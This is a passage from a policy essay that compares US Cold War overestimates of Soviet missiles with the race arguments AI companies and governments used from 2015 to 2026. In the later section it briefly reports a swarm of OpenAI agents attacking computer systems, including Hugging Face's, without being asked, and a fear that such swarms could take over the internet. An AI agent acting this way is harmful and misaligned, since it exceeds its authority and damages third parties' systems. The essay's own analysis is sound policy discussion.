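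Fear of a bomber gap added to the pressure to speed up production of the B-52, the new American heavy bomber. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers between 1954 and 1957. This fear cannot explain the whole fleet, since the Air Force had wanted a large one before anyone counted Soviet bombers.

### What the Americans saw, and what they inferred

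In March 1957 US intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet missile test in August and Sputnik in October, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* gave an earlier date, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By December analysts thought the Soviet programme might already be on a "crash" basis, according to CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

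In November 1957 a committee of outside experts, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report warning of a Soviet lead. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Eisenhower was sceptical, but its main points soon leaked to the press.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet tests, because radar stations near the Soviet border could track missiles in flight. By early 1960 they had counted 25 long-range firings. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from the Office of the Historian records that they now judged the programme to be proceeding in an "orderly fashion" and not as a crash effort. But they had not found any launch sites outside the test range, so they had to infer the number of missiles ready for use from what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders probably wanted.

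The same evidence could therefore support very different estimates. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems the designers needed to fix. The Air Force thought testing had stopped because the missile worked, and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The pause could fit either explanation, so it should have changed few minds before anyone could look for the launchers.

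Soviet leaders encouraged the higher estimates. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Soviet propaganda used the country's successes in space to suggest military strength. Khrushchev had fewer missiles than he implied. His bluff may have won him some respect abroad, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

The estimates also matched the interests of those who made them. According to a CIA summary, by the spring of 1961 the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 ICBMs in mid-1961, and the Air Force expected 200. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The Air Force would operate most of the American missiles built in response, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had a reason to guess low.

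Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. In an interview with The Real News, he recalled that his Air Force colleagues accused the other two services of keeping their estimates low to limit the Air Force's budget, and that he heard the word "treasonous". He was also told that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and missiles, believed in August 1961 that the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs.

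Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, thought the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith. "They weren't intentionally trying to mislead anybody," he said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. He was probably right about most of them, but they could still have been biased, and the Air Force chose the high reading year after year.

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, but their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were lower and more accurate. This suggests that the Americans went wrong mostly in their assumptions.

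### The election and the photographs

Someone leaked the Air Force's figures to Congress, and Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 campaign. Eisenhower replied in his last State of the Union message, in January 1961. He called the bomber gap "always a fiction", as Weapons and Warfare quotes him, and said the missile gap showed every sign of being one too.

McNamara's first priority was to examine the missile gap, and after three or four weeks he concluded that it favoured the United States. He later recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He admitted his conclusion to reporters in what he thought was a private briefing. When the news appeared that afternoon, Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun.

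McNamara remembered the CIA as agreeing with him, but its missile estimates were much too high. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. McNamara could dismiss the missile gap without more accurate estimates because the Americans had so many bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

US estimates of Soviet ICBM strength fell when satellites began to photograph possible ICBM sites. On 6 September 1961, the CIA warned the president that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" and that opinions in the agencies ranged from "a few" to 125 (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*). On 21 September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961, published by the Office of the Historian) put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers.

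The photographs showed three ICBM complexes under construction. At Yur'ya, the most advanced, eight launchers stood in pairs, and builders had started work only in the autumn of 1959. The launchers were designed for a smaller missile that was still in testing. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for something better.

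Many accounts put the Soviet force at four missiles. Ellsberg's memoir attributes this figure to the 1961 estimate, and both *Are you really in a race?* and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeat it, but the figure does not appear in the estimate. The analysts thought Plesetsk, the only complex that might already have been in use, could have "as few as two" launchers but possibly four or more. They allowed for others they had not found, because they had good coverage of only just over half of the most likely areas. The Air Force dissented and put the total at about 50. The Navy doubted that Plesetsk was an ICBM base.

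The true figure seems to be four launchers, but analysts settled on it only later. A later estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection lists only four launchers for the first missile, all at one complex, and Garthoff gives four as the actual number for 1961. The United States was ahead, with about 40 ICBMs. But officials didn't have the figure of four in September 1961, which made it harder to argue for stopping the American build-up. They had a range that might be wrong, a dissenting estimate five times its low end, and a forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963.

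### Telling Moscow, and what Ellsberg lost

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Ellsberg, who had helped to shape the speech, hoped that Khrushchev would stop using his bluff to threaten the Western position in Berlin once he knew it had failed.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech did harm. It came during a Soviet party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and it looked like an attempt to humiliate him. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested nine days later, but this is poor evidence of a reaction to the speech, because the September estimate already mentions Soviet statements about a 100-megaton weapon. The speech more plausibly contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962, because he had few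 missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory and this was now public knowledge.

Ellsberg was not cleared to see the new estimate and learned about it at the Pentagon through a breach of security. He could not tell his colleagues at RAND, because everyone involved would have lost their access. He had worked there for three years on how to deter a surprise attack, sometimes for seventy hours a week. He and another young analyst had not joined the pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

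Ellsberg had thought of Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons", who would make every effort to be able to destroy or blackmail the United States. The supposed missile gap was both a result of this belief and the main evidence for it. If the Soviet Union had wanted to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, its only chance was from 1959 to 1962, and it passed up that chance by building almost no intercontinental missiles. He wrote that the news "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

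His conclusion is partly right. The small force is strong evidence that Soviet leaders were not racing to strike first in 1961, but weaker evidence about what they wanted in the long run. The analysts who found so few launchers still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practical, and within ten years it had about 1,500.

Officials showed little interest in either question. Ellsberg cites Garthoff, who had served on a group that reviewed American forces in light of the new estimate. The group decided that the planned forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether there might now be too many.

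### The programme after the gap

The American build-up started before the gap closed and continued afterwards. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) describes how Kennedy and McNamara sped up production of the submarine-launched Polaris missile as the quickest way to close the supposed gap. McNamara told NATO ministers in December 1963 that the United States had more than doubled the warheads in its alert forces in 24 months (*Remarks by Secretary McNamara*, 1963). Nearly all of this growth came after the September estimate.

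The largest programme was Minuteman, an ICBM that could sit in an underground silo ready to fire. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force wanted as many as 10,000. He recalls McNamara saying that he could not really justify more than about 400, but that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also heard that an adviser had recommended the programme to Kennedy as a way to stimulate the economy. This is one man's memory of private remarks, but the United States did stop at 1,000, and such a round number may not have come from a calculation of military need.

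Some of the American missile buildup was reasonable insurance, because missiles in silos and submarines made a surprise attack less tempting whatever the Soviet Union had. That benefit had little to do with the missile gap and did not require 1,000 Minutemen. The United States built the type of missile that suited the danger, but the number looks like suboptimal arming.

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more. The Americans did not know its intentions, so they insured themselves with Minuteman and Polaris missiles. He insisted that what they knew at the time had justified the decision.

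McNamara (1967), *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, also described the force the United States had built as insurance. It had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of those could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons, 440 would still remain.

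McNamara gave two explanations for the excess. One was the need to plan for the "worst plausible case". The other was a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, which created pressure from many directions to buy far more of any system that worked well than prudence required (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Only the first explanation defends the build-up as insurance. He also argued that each side's actions, or even its potential actions, necessarily triggered reactions by the other.

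### An answer to a defence that stayed small

McNamara's speech was mainly about defences against missiles. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and American analysts had found signs of a second, larger one. According to a secret paper from the 1960s in the National Security Archive, the second system might be meant for either missiles or bombers. It was for bombers, but some Air Force and Pentagon analysts decided that it must be for missiles because it made little sense against the way American bombers planned to attack. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles.

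The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at separate targets. An interceptor can stop only one warhead, so a missile that carries three forces the defender to use at least three interceptors. This made sense against 7,000 interceptors, since the United States had 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles. But the 1972 treaty on missile defences and its 1974 protocol limited each country to 100 launchers. Even if all those interceptors had worked, they could have stopped only about 6 per cent of an American force with one warhead per missile.

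The United States began deploying the new warheads in 1970 and continued after the treaty had removed their main public justification. By then planners valued them because they let the same number of missiles cover more targets. The Soviet Union followed about five years later. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and Americans soon feared that a few hundred of them could destroy all the Minuteman silos. In this case the American precaution helped create a new threat, although Soviet designers might well have developed multiple warheads anyway.

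### Wohlstetter's count

By the early 1970s many critics of the arms race believed that the United States regularly overestimated the Soviet Union and then built too much in response. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack, checked this belief against 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that two Secretaries of Defense had given Congress in the years after the missile gap. He left out weapons already visibly under construction.

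The forecasts were too low. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, found that the Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases and the top of the range in 42. On average, the force grew by at least twice as much as the secretaries had expected.

The secret estimates were no more accurate. In October 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which wanted a higher figure, expected only 600 to 900. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. An article in The New Republic from those years said the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race".

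Wohlstetter also denied that high estimates lead automatically to large programmes. McNamara had cited the growing Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a heavy defence of American cities, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, planners underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have ICBMs, and partly for that reason they spent heavily on defences against bombers. He added that American spending on strategic forces had mostly fallen since the mid-1950s, which does not fit the idea of an arms race.

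This refutes the claim that American officials always overestimated the Soviet Union. But the count of 49 out of 51 is less conclusive than it seems, because the forecasts were not independent and successive reports repeated the same mistaken assumption about the same missiles. Wohlstetter also started counting after the missile gap, so his sample leaves out the largest overestimate.

Although the forecasts were too low, the two countries may still have been reacting to each other. Garthoff points out that American analysts almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be a response to American ones. If the 1,000 Minuteman missiles helped to persuade Soviet leaders to build more, analysts who ignored this effect would forecast too few Soviet missiles. Garthoff does not show how large the effect was, and others doubt it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) rejects the idea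 that American restraint would have produced Soviet restraint. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, who concluded from Soviet documents that the main cause of the build-up was the inertia of the Soviet arms industry. If Podvig is right, the bureaucratic account explains the build-up better than fear or a plan of conquest does.

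### Team B

The low forecasts damaged the CIA's reputation. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside critics to examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. His predecessor, William Colby, had refused a similar request because he could not see how an ad hoc group would do better. The panel that studied Soviet intentions, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

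Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. It argued that American analysts believed nobody could win a nuclear war and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. This was a fair explanation of the mistakes of the 1960s. But Team B replaced the assumption that Moscow wanted only deterrence with the assumption that Moscow wanted superiority, and then treated nearly everything it saw as confirmation. When Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in service and have escaped notice, which no search could have disproved.

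Team B's forecasts were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Garthoff later wrote that virtually all of the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*.

The panel was still influential. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Podvig describes how official estimates adopted the panel's view that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Politicians warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Podvig found from Soviet records that the missiles were not accurate enough to do this in the years when Americans feared it most. Garthoff calls this a second missile gap. Unlike in 1961, the Soviet missiles existed and satellites had counted them, so the argument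 had moved to accuracy and intentions, which are much harder to judge from photographs.

### Why the errors ran both ways

The table compares the main forecasts with what the Soviet Union had.

| Estimate | Date | What the Soviet Union had | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953 | July 1948, repeated August 1949 | A successful test on 29 August 1949 | Faster work on the hydrogen bomb |
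| 700–800 heavy bombers by about 1960 | 1955–57 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers | Pressure for more B-52s |
| A coming Soviet lead in ICBMs (Gaither Report) | November 1957 | No operational ICBMs | Calls for 600 ICBMs instead of 80 |
| Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | December 1957 | 4 | Larger missile programmes |
| Up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963 | August 1960 | A force that levelled off at 209 in 1963–65 | Faster production of Polaris |
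| 10–25 ICBM launchers | September 1961 | 4 | Build-up continues to 1,000 Minutemen |
| 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | October 1964 | 1,371 | Minuteman force held at 1,000 |
| Up to 7,000 missile-defence launchers | Late 1960s | No more than 100 allowed after 1974 | Several warheads on each missile |

Mirror-imaging contributed to both underestimates and overestimates of the Soviet Union. It made the Soviet bomb seem distant in 1949 and Soviet bombers seem numerous a few years later. In the 1960s it led analysts to expect that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a deterrent, as McNamara said he was.

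Worst-case planning mainly raised estimates. Garthoff describes analysts who thought that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. This applies the insurance case to the evidence and counts the same caution twice. If analysts raise their estimate to be safe, and officials then add a margin of their own when they decide how much to build, nobody has decided how much safety the country is paying for in total. An analyst who gives an honest best guess, with a range, leaves that choice to the officials.

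Self-interest explains part of the missile gap. The Air Force had the highest estimates, stood to gain the most from them and was the slowest to give them up, as one would expect if the threat was serving other aims. But its 1964 estimate was far too low, when it had just as much to gain from a high figure. Its interests affected how its estimates compared with those of the other agencies, but all of the agencies tended to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

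The analysts also seem to have overcorrected. The panic of 1957 followed a surprise, the low forecasts of the 1960s followed an embarrassing overestimate, and Garthoff traces the alarm of the 1970s directly to those low forecasts. Trying not to repeat a recent mistake can make people more likely to make the opposite one.

From 1963 the agencies were usually accurate about the missiles the Soviet Union had and would have within a year or two, because a launch complex took about two years to build and satellites let them watch the work. Their five-year forecasts remained poor. The September 1961 estimate gave no figure beyond mid-1963, partly because its analysts saw "a good chance" that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many missiles they wanted.

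## How AI developers and governments have used the argument

AI developers have used the rival argument since before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

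### From Google to China

Altman did not explain why Google would be worse than another developer. In a second email that June, he proposed that the new laboratory create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", so he seems to have worried more about one company's power than about an accident or a war. Google was at least a real competitor, since it had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, the year before.

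By September 2017 the founders were applying the argument to one another. Musk wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI. Two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded him of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. They wrote that they shared this fear, and so thought it was a bad idea to give Musk a structure that would let him do the same.

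In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. None of the atomic documents of 1939 to 1942 had included a condition for stopping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

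Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 on a related argument. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" (among those who build the most capable models) than to leave the frontier to others. The rivals in this version were mostly other American laboratories, and the fear was that they would be careless. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* gave a second reason, which would hold even if the company had no competitors. Many safety problems might appear only in very capable models, so researchers needed such models to study.

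In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the strategy a race to the top, in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. He rejects a common reading of it as "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

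Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence, which is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate. The two writers agree that Anthropic's success speeds up its rivals, a side effect missing from the insurance case for the atomic bomb, but they disagree about whether the safety gains justify it.

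In 2024 both Altman and Amodei applied the argument to China. In July Altman argued in The Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that "there is no third option". He wanted better security, more data centres and power plants, and a diplomatic strategy for AI. In October Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* recommended that democracies gain a clear advantage by securing their supply chain, keeping advanced chips from their adversaries and "scaling quickly".

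OpenAI soon cited Chinese competition to argue for other policies. In March 2025 it told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies had no fair-use right to copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was already defending copyright lawsuits from The New York Times and others, so it wanted that right regardless of what China did. Altman had also changed his view of regulation. In May 2023 he proposed to the Senate an agency to license powerful AI systems. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead.

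The fact that developers named a new rival does not prove that the argument was a pretext, because in 2025 they faced both the old rival and the new one. Google was still competing, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to OpenAI's best. The copyright request is more suspicious, because it served an interest that OpenAI had before it started talking about China.

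### Manhattan Projects in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed first among its annual recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for AI supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence for this claim, which is the argument's second premise and the one that most needed support.

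On a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the United States was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and had to win this race as it had won the first. His main request was for more electricity. That July his department chose four federal sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge, where the wartime uranium plants had stood. The comparison is less encouraging than Wright suggested, because Germany never reached the industrial stage of the first race.

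President Trump's *AI Action Plan*, published the same month and titled *Winning the Race*, made "global dominance" in AI the goal. The race with adversaries had already been used to argue for building power plants. In December 2025 Trump cited it in an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the most explicit government use of the analogy. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. Its opening describes a race for technological dominance but names no competitor. Faster research on energy, materials and medicine would be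 worth funding even if there were no competitor.

Officials have used the name of the Manhattan Project for a plan to reach AGI, a campaign for power plants and a research platform. Only the commission's plan for AGI resembles the original, which was a single effort to reach a decisive technology before an enemy did. Unlike their wartime predecessors, these officials talk about the race in public, and they need support from voters, companies and Congress.

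### From building to releasing

Developers also use the argument to decide when to release a model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November removed much of the reason for holding Claude back. Anthropic began releasing Claude the next year and explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

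A competitor clause in a company's safety policy applies this reasoning by letting the company relax a safeguard if rivals release comparable systems without one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains such a clause. Suppose OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and another developer releases an equally capable model without them. OpenAI could lower its own requirement, since people whom its model refused could use the other one. But it would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy applies similar reasoning to delays. Its 2023 version promised to pause training whenever safeguards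 fell behind. The version of February 2026, as TIME described it, promises a delay only if Anthropic judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. OpenAI's clause requires stronger evidence than the wartime argument did, because only something a rival has already done can trigger it, but it still allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else.

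### The proposals to slow down

In the summer of 2026 American officials and companies were still citing China mainly as a reason to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July Anthropic asked for tighter export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap, partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

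On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By asking for an international effort, they offered an answer to the objection that a rival would carry on.

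Amodei adopted their phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

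Amodei concluded that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they escaped disaster, could "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei asked in the same essay for a ban on selling powerful chips to China, because the further behind China is, the longer American companies can spend on safety.

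Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei does not specify which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, or how a better model would lead to military control. Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government.

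In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. They would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one.

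Anthropic had also begun to slow down on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that it also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones.

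Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. But if OpenAI and Google keep going, Anthropic would lose its place among American companies before the United States lost any of its lead.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model of AI progress. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly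 too low. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would cause a delay shorter than a six-month lead, so the United States could adopt it under Amodei's own rule even if China did nothing.

Lifland would go further, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would first pause AI research to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei both fear a Chinese lead, and differ mainly over how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland expects it to take longer, so he sees that fear as a reason to seek a deal.

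### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the September proposal. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump saw AI leadership as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation to keep the American advantage. Trump and Amodei both reasoned from competition with China, but Trump concluded that the United States could not slow down, while Amodei concluded that it could slow down by the length of its lead.

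David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made a different objection. He told the laboratories to slow down if they thought they should, without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He called the November plan regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning that the companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit.

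Anthropic had already answered the first point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. This is the argument that an adversary will build it first, applied to American competitors. It is a fair reason not to stop for years but a weak reason to avoid short delays, as Anthropic showed when it delayed its own training in November. On the second point, Amodei replied that liability should stay but could not ensure safety alone.

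Sacks is right that Anthropic has an interest, and critics who want more regulation agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader gains from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position, though this doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

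China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar view from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who noted that Amodei admitted the need for cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. American companies may regard a longer lead as time for safety work, but Chinese officials cannot be sure the companies will use it that way, which is the security dilemma. The chip controls that make a slowdown acceptable to Amodei also make it harder for him to win China's cooperation.

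After a state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported Bessent's statement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The leaders, who had earlier described a race, were now discussing limits on it, but they had not yet accepted any that would slow either side.

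The table sets out the main uses of the argument by date.

| Date | Speaker | Rival | Fear | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | One company gets there first | A new laboratory |
| 2021–23 | Anthropic | Less careful developers | Unsafe models at the frontier | To build frontier models itself |
| July 2024 | Altman | Authoritarian governments | They shape AI | Data centres, power, security |
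| November 2024 | US-China commission | China | China reaches AGI first | A government AGI programme |
| February 2025 | Wright | Foreign competitors | Losing the AI race | More electricity |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | China | Chinese developers have more data | Fair-use rights |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Any developer with weaker safeguards | Its own safeguards achieve little | Permission to relax them |
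| November 2025 | Trump | None named | Losing technological dominance | The Genesis Mission |
| September 2026 | Trump | China | Losing the lead | No slowdown |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Accidents and military domination | A slowdown no longer than the lead, and chip controls |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Authoritarian states | They build AI first | No general pause |

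### When the reasons changed and when the conduct did

From 2015 until the summer of 2026, AI developers kept building more capable models while the rivals they cited as the reason changed from Google to one another and then to China. OpenAI began as a non-profit alternative to Google and became a business that cited national competition when asking for favourable copyright rules. The Manhattan Project's reason for continuing also changed in 1944–45, from the threat of a German bomb to victory over Japan, but the resemblance is only partial because none of the AI rivals had dropped out.

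In October 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale AI quickly to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In 2026 he wanted them to slow down, though he still treated those states as rivals and did not say that China had become weaker or less dangerous. He cited faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, which both bear on the danger of hurrying. He changed his advice because of evidence about the technology, whereas in 1944 evidence about Germany did little to slow the atomic project.

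Anthropic's conduct also changed, though not by much yet. The company made some sacrifices by letting in outside evaluators, moving staff and delaying a training run. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

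Amodei's own explanation is that circumstances changed. In the September essay he writes that a pause, which campaigners proposed in a 2023 open letter, "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show real failures that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

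This is a reasonable answer for alignment research, but it is less convincing for the other things a delay could provide. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give governments time to set up oversight, which did not depend on having better models to study. And if the American lead over China was longer then, slowing down would have used up a smaller share of it. Outsiders can at least test part of the explanation. Amodei has said that the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, and a second postponement while its American rivals went on training would be much stronger evidence of a change than the first.

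## Whether the nuclear pattern carries over to AI

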